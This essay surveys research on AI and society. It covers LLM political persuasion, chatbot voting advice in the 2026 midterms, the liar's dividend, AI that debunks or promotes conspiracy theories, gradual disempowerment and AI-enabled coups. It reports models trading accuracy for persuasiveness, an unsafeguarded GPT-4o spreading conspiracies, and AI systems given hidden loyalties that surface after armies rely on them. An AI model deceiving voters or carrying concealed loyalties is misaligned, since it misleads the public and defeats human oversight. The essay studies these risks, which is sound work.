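An earlier and much larger study had already suggested that information mattered most. The preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a paper that *Science* published in December 2025, describes conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 language models on 707 political issues. The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying lots of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told a model to be as persuasive as it could.

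In this study, giving the models information about the listener added less than half a point on average, though many people fear that AI will find the one argument that works on each person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

But the strategy that worked best also made the models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o used other strategies, fact-checking software rated 78% of its claims as accurate. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on information, the figure fell to 62%. They also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinion by about 16 points, and that roughly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

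False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model that has to produce twenty facts in favour of a policy runs out of good ones. Listeners may not notice, since people in the 2026 experiments who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

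Large AI companies could train their models to argue more honestly, but this would not stop other people from building persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and had a second model choose the most persuasive of a dozen possible replies at each turn. The small model was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Talking to an AI model can also change which candidate people prefer, which might be harder than changing their views on a policy they have hardly considered. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed preferences more than television-style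 video adverts usually do, again mainly through facts and evidence. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all the models to be truthful.

About a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' study remained more than a month later. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% remained after one month. In the 2026 follow-up, about 14% remained after most of a year. These results suggest that a single conversation can have a lasting effect, but that most of it fades before the next election unless something renews it.

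### Why an election is different

Researchers pay people to talk with the AI in an experiment, but a campaign has to find voters who are willing to argue about housing policy with a machine for 15 minutes. Those who agree are probably more interested in politics than most and may have already made up their minds. Many others will delete the campaign's message. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point, that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

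Voters also hear from the other side. Someone who talks to a chatbot supporting one candidate may later see an advert for the opponent and discuss both with her husband. If both campaigns use equally good chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, each participant heard from a model on only one side. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) gives this as a reason to doubt that the results would carry over to real politics. The warning might have put people on their guard, so it isn't obvious which way it biases the results.

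These objections are weaker when voters seek out the chatbot. A person who asks ChatGPT about the candidates has chosen to listen, and she may not think it is taking a side that anyone needs to rebut. Some users confide in a chatbot every day or depend on it emotionally. They might give its opinions more weight than a stranger's, but the experiments did not test this.

### The midterms of November 2026

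Before the American midterm elections on 3 November, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican but rejects candidates from Trump's movement, and it compared the candidates with his views. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) presents him as one of a growing number of voters who use it this way.

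*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew survey from mid-October in which only 8% of adults had so far used chatbots for information about the elections. Of those, 40% had asked for suggestions on how to vote, which is about 3% of all adults. If 3% of a million voters asked a chatbot for advice and one in 20 of them switched to the same party as a result, 1,500 people would switch. The gap between the parties would change by 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race, and in reality the switches would probably go in both directions.

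Yale University researchers had about 2,500 people look for election information with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. Some 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate, and people who already used chatbots every week were much more likely to ask for advice. When users asked for a recommendation without describing their views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once users had explained their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. The researchers did not check whether the recommendations were accurate or biased.

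A test by Princeton University researchers seems to contradict this. They sent questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 people in five states with close Senate races, and ChatGPT named a preferred candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But these were single questions that mentioned one priority, such as the cost of living, whereas the Yale participants could explain themselves and ask again. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), all five chatbots that journalists tried at first declined to recommend anyone, but four gave lists of candidates when the journalists persisted and claimed to be in a hurry.

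The Princeton team repeated its test about a week after the vote, this time asking whom people should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named one candidate as the better match, usually a Democrat, in 34 of 616 answers. ChatGPT had also stopped citing the official voting information that OpenAI had added for the election. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense of the question caused the change.

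They also compared ChatGPT's answers with and without its memory of the user. Before the election, memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. Afterwards the shift was 0.08, which could be chance. The effect was very small, though people would have fewer facts in common if each chatbot gave its users only what suited their politics. The results are preliminary, and the researchers used two AI models to judge how partisan each answer was.

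Factual errors may have mattered more than bias. In October, Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that studies democracy, tested seven chatbots and AI search tools. It found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date in about a third of its answers and ChatGPT in about a tenth. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run some of their Claude tests through an interface for software developers, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers replied that they had checked the ordinary website and found similar results. NPR also reports that campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to find and repeat, so an answer that looks neutral may come from a candidate's staff.

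These studies show that chatbots gave advice and made errors, and that relatively few Americans consulted them. None of the studies measured whether a chatbot changed anyone's vote.

### Calling real evidence fake

People who disagree about politics can still agree that something happened if there is a recording of it. Fake recordings can fool people, but they can also make real ones easier to deny. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit to the guilty the "liar's dividend". Someone caught on tape can claim that the tape is a deepfake without having to make a fake or prove that anyone else did. The excuse becomes more believable as the public sees more convincing fakes.

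In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had been used to fake the crowd in a photograph of Kamala Harris's rally at an airport near Detroit. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. A secret recording of two people in an office has no other witnesses or footage to confirm it. If one of them says it is fake, the public may have to rely on experts whom many people don't trust.

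In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. For scandals people had read about, the false denial increased support for the politician, even among people from the other party, and it worked better than apologising or keeping quiet.

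The denials mostly failed when people had seen the video. This is encouraging, but people may have believed the video because convincing fakes were still unusual when the researchers ran the experiments. AI video has improved a great deal since, so the same denials could become more effective. They also did not reduce people's general trust in the media, although a single statement in an experiment is a weak test of what years of such claims might do.

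Detection software and digital records of where a picture came from could help people identify fakes, but they can leave an honest person worse off. A genuine video filmed on an old phone may have no such record, and a politician could cite the missing record as evidence of forgery. Several independent recordings of the same event are harder to dismiss as fake.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

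A machine that can supply facts quickly can also be used to counter falsehoods. People who believe in a conspiracy theory often know many details about it that their friends have never heard of and can't answer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand thought a language model might do better. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), they asked 2,190 American believers to describe a theory and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic.

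Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, so a person who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically end at about 64. The reduction was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

This effect lasted better than the changes in political opinion. One possible reason is that a belief about what happened can depend on a few pieces of evidence, and someone who learns that a key photograph was misdated has a reason to remember it. Opinions about taxes or a candidate also depend on values, and people hear new arguments about them every week. But the participants had agreed to discuss their beliefs in exchange for money, and most people who are sure the Moon landings were faked probably don't ask a chatbot to argue against that belief.

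A follow-up by Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on people believing that machines are neutral.

In another follow-up, a 2026 preprint titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue for or against it. A version without its usual safeguards increased belief about as effectively as it reduced it, and the ordinary version gave similar results. Participants also rated the AI more favourably when it promoted the theory.

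A second conversation, in which the AI corrected its earlier claims, reversed the new beliefs. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, presumably because there is little accurate evidence for them. A developer can build that instruction into its own chatbot, but someone who runs a downloaded model to spread a conspiracy theory can leave it out.

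## Gradual loss of human control over institutions

People could lose control of their institutions without anyone deceiving or attacking them. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles. Most research on loss of control concerns AI systems that abruptly turn on people, but Kulveit and colleagues think that steady progress in AI could also leave people permanently without a say in their future.

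*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people no longer have meaningful influence over where their civilisation is going, and they have no realistic way to get it back. The second condition is hard to meet. A city that lets software run its traffic lights hands over thousands of decisions a day, but its council can still change the software or switch it off.

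### Why institutions need people

Governments and companies serve people partly because they cannot do without them. An employer needs workers, who can leave or strike, and a shop needs customers. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Even a religion or a newspaper needs people to pay attention to it. Votes and legal rights give people some of their influence, but they also have influence because others depend on them. The argument for gradual disempowerment builds on this:

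1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, money, consent and attention.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more roles.
3. Organisations that keep people in those roles fall behind those that replace them, so even reluctant organisations follow.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to insist.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others, until people can no longer reverse them.

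The third step explains why people might keep handing over decisions when they would rather not. A bank that has a human officer read every loan application may be slower and more expensive than one that lets AI decide, and it will lose customers. Banks can therefore end up leaving loan decisions to AI even if no banker wants people out of banking. The customers in *R.U.R.* became dependent on robots in much the same way.

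The fifth step is about why governments might fail to help. A company that earns more by replacing people can spend more on lobbying and advertising. If that spending leads to more favorable laws and public opinion, the company can replace people faster and earn even more.

Culture could also change. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises its point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. Customs that left people unable to feed themselves would have died out with their followers. Once AI does the work, this constraint no longer stops harmful customs from spreading.

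None of these steps requires a misaligned AI system.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on people's wages and purchases and $10 billion from AI companies. If a tenth of the population stops working and spending in protest, the government loses about $8 billion. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government still collects $100 billion, but $20 billion comes from people and $70 billion from AI companies. The same protest would now cost the government about $2 billion, while a company that pays half of the AI taxes could threaten to leave, which would cost it $35 billion.

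Elections continue in that country and nobody has broken the law, but the finance minister has good reason to listen to the company first. If the company wants land and electricity for another data centre, residents who object have less to bargain with. School budgets become easier to cut, because educated workers no longer bring in much revenue. The government also uses AI to inspect tax returns and draft laws, so fewer citizens work in government, where they might have objected.

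Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals and so need little from their citizens. Such states often, but not always, neglect their people. *When capital buys intelligence*, a forum post on the same worry, contrasts Equatorial Guinea, where oil revenue barely reaches ordinary citizens, with Norway, which spends its petroleum wealth on generous social services. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing dependence on resource income did not generally make them less democratic.

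A well-run democracy might therefore tax AI as Norway taxes oil, and its citizens might live very well. But oil never replaced Norway's teachers, police officers or soldiers. Norway shows that a government can treat people well when it has another source of money, but not that it would do so if it didn't need them at all.

Pensioners may be a better comparison. Most no longer work and none fight, yet governments in rich democracies treat them with great care because so many of them vote. Votes can protect people who have little else to bargain with, as long as officials, judges and soldiers carry out what the voters decide.

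### Seizing power with AI

Anyone who tries to overthrow a government today needs a lot of people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a small group could use it to replace the people who might refuse. They describe three ways this could happen:

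- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to be loyal to him personally.
- Someone at an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty that shows itself only after the army and the government have come to rely on them.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into computers.

A coup is a different danger from gradual disempowerment, although both begin with AI replacing people. A coup has a culprit and a winner, while gradual disempowerment may have neither. Even the owners of the AI companies could have to do what their systems recommend or lose to a competitor. Gradual disempowerment could also make a coup easier. If an army replaces most of its soldiers with AI to save money, it also removes most of the people who could refuse an unlawful order.

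Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, auditors to test systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems so that no group has a monopoly. Sharing access could conflict with efforts to prevent gradual disempowerment, because more organisations with powerful AI means more competition, which pushes them to replace people.

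Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so the case rests on the history of ordinary coups and on guesses about what AI will be able to do. Armies still depend on people to repair, supply and guard their machines. A government that wanted to keep the human check could reserve jobs that involve making arrests or firing weapons for people, even where machines would do them better.

### AI as a normal technology

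The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society about as profoundly and as slowly as electricity did. They made this case in a 2025 essay and restated it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that before a more capable AI model can affect society, developers have to turn it into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Language models come first, then code editors that use them, then individuals who make simple apps for themselves, and finally software that adapts to each person to an extreme degree.

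The later stages can take decades. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Individuals can also be slow to adopt new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor report that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after their release.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people have many chances to shape AI's effects, because AI does good or harm only when somebody uses it. They also conclude that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Even if a system became much better at chemistry, for instance, its drugs would still need a regulator's approval before anyone could sell them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI systems without first solving the alignment problem, and in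 the original essay they expect much human work to consist of supervising AI.

Slow adoption does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues, because the process they describe is itself slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, similarly objects that the two wrongly infer that AI is like earlier technologies from the claim that its effects will arrive gradually. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* questions the word "normal" for a technology that might, within a few decades, replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant "normal" to suggest mundane or predictable.

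A better answer is that people have many chances to intervene, but it depends on whether they can take them without losing to competitors. Air traffic control kept its old equipment partly because no rival could take its passengers. Banks lack that protection, as do armies facing enemies with faster weapons. If competition does limit intervention, people are more likely to keep control of courts and local councils than of financial markets or wars.

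Supervision also works only if the AI system cannot talk the supervisor out of objecting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers is some evidence against this, though giving away a few pence is a very small sacrifice.

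The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor name the concentration of power and the decline of democracy among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology. They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so they are partly arguing that people should keep control. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. They found that guests who disagreed about existential risk rarely disputed the current facts, and mostly differed over forecasts and over what causes what. Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues fits this pattern, because they differ over the effects of competition and whether an institution that keeps people in charge can survive it.

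### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the disempowerment argument for leaving out conflict. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes things worse, as when companies use money to gain influence and influence to gain more money. But people who see this happening may strike, sue, vote differently or smash machines, and each of these could slow or reverse the process. In his view, their paper depicts a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which is not how societies have usually treated powerful inventions.

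Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Expectations about AI could likewise cause political upheaval long before AI could run a government. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". It makes a smooth decline in human control less likely, but the conflict could itself be destructive. He acknowledges that his historical examples do not show that AI will follow the same course.

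Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this in advance. They argue that people would struggle to coordinate to stop the process because pressure in one area weakens their defences in the others. Voters might want to protect human jobs, but the companies that gain from replacing people would spend their profits to change voters' minds. This is a reason to expect that stopping the process would be hard, but it doesn't show that people would fail, and Jedlička seems right that the paper says too little about how they might succeed.

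Who is right may depend on timing. Strikes work when employers need workers, and tax revolts work when governments need taxes, so resistance is most effective early, when the harm is still hard to see. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a sympathetic forum essay, suggests that even the original argument may be too hopeful, because it assumes society still functions well enough to understand what is happening to it.

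*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people might lose that ability. Public debate moves from one outrage to the next, which makes human deliberation look slow and wasteful, so officials reasonably hand more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making those decisions, much as students do when a chatbot solves their problems, and become less able to tell when the AI is wrong. They keep their votes and formal authority, but no one is still able to do the job differently.

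Governments have already given up some control to computer systems and regained it. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used a computer system to estimate people's incomes and send them demands for repayment, with little human checking. The scheme, known as Robodebt, was unlawful, and in 2020, after court challenges and years of complaints, the government agreed to refund A$721 million. The system was far simpler than a language model, but the case supports both sides of the argument. People did regain control, because there were still lawyers, journalists and judges who could work out what the computer had done. But it took them more than four years to stop a scheme whose basic error was easy to explain.

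One objection is that if everyone had an honest AI adviser, it would warn them early that they were losing influence and tell them what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI system faithful to its user would not be enough. Suppose a thousand shopkeepers in a town all have honest advisers. Each adviser correctly says that replacing the staff with AI would help the shop, and perhaps adds that the town will suffer if every shop does it. No shopkeeper can stop the other 999. But Kulveit and colleagues underrate how much the advisers could help the shopkeepers negotiate an agreement, which would be much harder without AI.

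### What could be measured now

Gradual loss of human control is hard to detect when elections and laws stay in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective). But someone has to judge which kinds of influence count, and a country where everyone has some say could get the same score as one where a few people have all of it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even for military AI alone, the idea still needs a formal framework to define it clearly. It suggests that researchers could eventually follow the same institutions over time and look for a decline in human influence before the worst effects arrive.

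Some useful measures of human control would not need a complete theory. A welfare office could publish the share of its decisions that no person reviewed, how long reviewers spent on the rest, and how often they overruled the software. A reviewer who approves 400 cases a day and changes none is probably not reviewing them. A tax authority could report how much of its revenue comes from a handful of AI companies. The most telling test might be to switch the AI off for a week and see whether the staff can still do the work. None of these figures would prove that people were losing control, since an office with good software might rarely need to overrule it. The office could give reviewers some cases with known errors and see whether they catch them.

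A narrower study, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might leave users with a distorted picture of reality, make value judgments for them, or lead them to act against their own values. It calls this situational disempowerment and distinguishes it from deference, since there is nothing wrong with taking good advice. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters, and some users appeared to send messages Claude had written to people they knew, unedited. Potentially disempowering conversations became more frequent over time, and users tended to rate them more highly than others.

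The study covered one company's chatbot and judged conversations by their text, so it could not show what most users did next. Little of it is directly about institutions. *Who's in Charge?* suggests a link through competition at work, a hypothesis that the conversations do not test. If people who let AI make their judgments get more done than people who think for themselves, employers will prefer them, and important work will increasingly reflect values that nobody at the company holds.

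### Purpose in a world that doesn't need effort

The philosopher John Danaher argues that something could be missing from people's lives even if AI runs everything well and they remain free and rich. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), he says that people have good reasons to welcome the end of work, but he worries that the same technology will also replace human effort outside work. On many accounts, much of what makes a life meaningful is contributing to something valuable outside oneself, for example by curing a disease, discovering a truth or helping a neighbour. If machines do all of these better, people can still do medical research as a hobby, but their efforts will no longer make much difference to whether diseases get cured.

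More leisure or a higher income would not solve this, because the problem is that people's actions would no longer affect what happens in the world. Retired people often live happily, but that is poor evidence that people could live well without such influence, because retirees can still look after grandchildren, run a charity or remember a career in which others relied on them.

The best-known reply to this worry comes from an earlier book, *The Grasshopper* (1978), in which the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a Utopia where people can have anything they want at once. He argued that they would spend their time playing games, and defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but that would defeat the purpose. By this definition, a man who builds a house by hand when a machine could make him one instantly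 is playing a game, and so is a scientist who refuses to look up an answer that a computer already has. Danaher himself took up the idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), where he defends a life of games as a good one. Games let people develop skill, show courage and achieve difficult things, even if a machine plays better. People still play chess, for example, decades after a computer beat the world champion.

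Suits saw a weakness in his own Utopia. His character the Grasshopper has a vision in which people there learn that their house-building and science were only games, decide that their lives were not worth living, and vanish. Some people would surely feel that way, because a surgeon who takes pride in saving lives would not be consoled by winning at simulated surgery, though others might not mind. They would disagree about what makes an achievement worth having, which no study of AI could settle.

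Some activities also lose their point if anyone else does them. A machine can write a better letter to a grieving friend, but the friend may care more about who wrote it. Raising one's own children is another example, and governing oneself may be too. If citizens value making their own laws, an AI system that made better ones would not give them what they wanted. They would have to make the decisions themselves. A parliament that debates while machines make the real decisions would be playing a game in Suits's sense, voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles, and its members might be unhappy to learn this.
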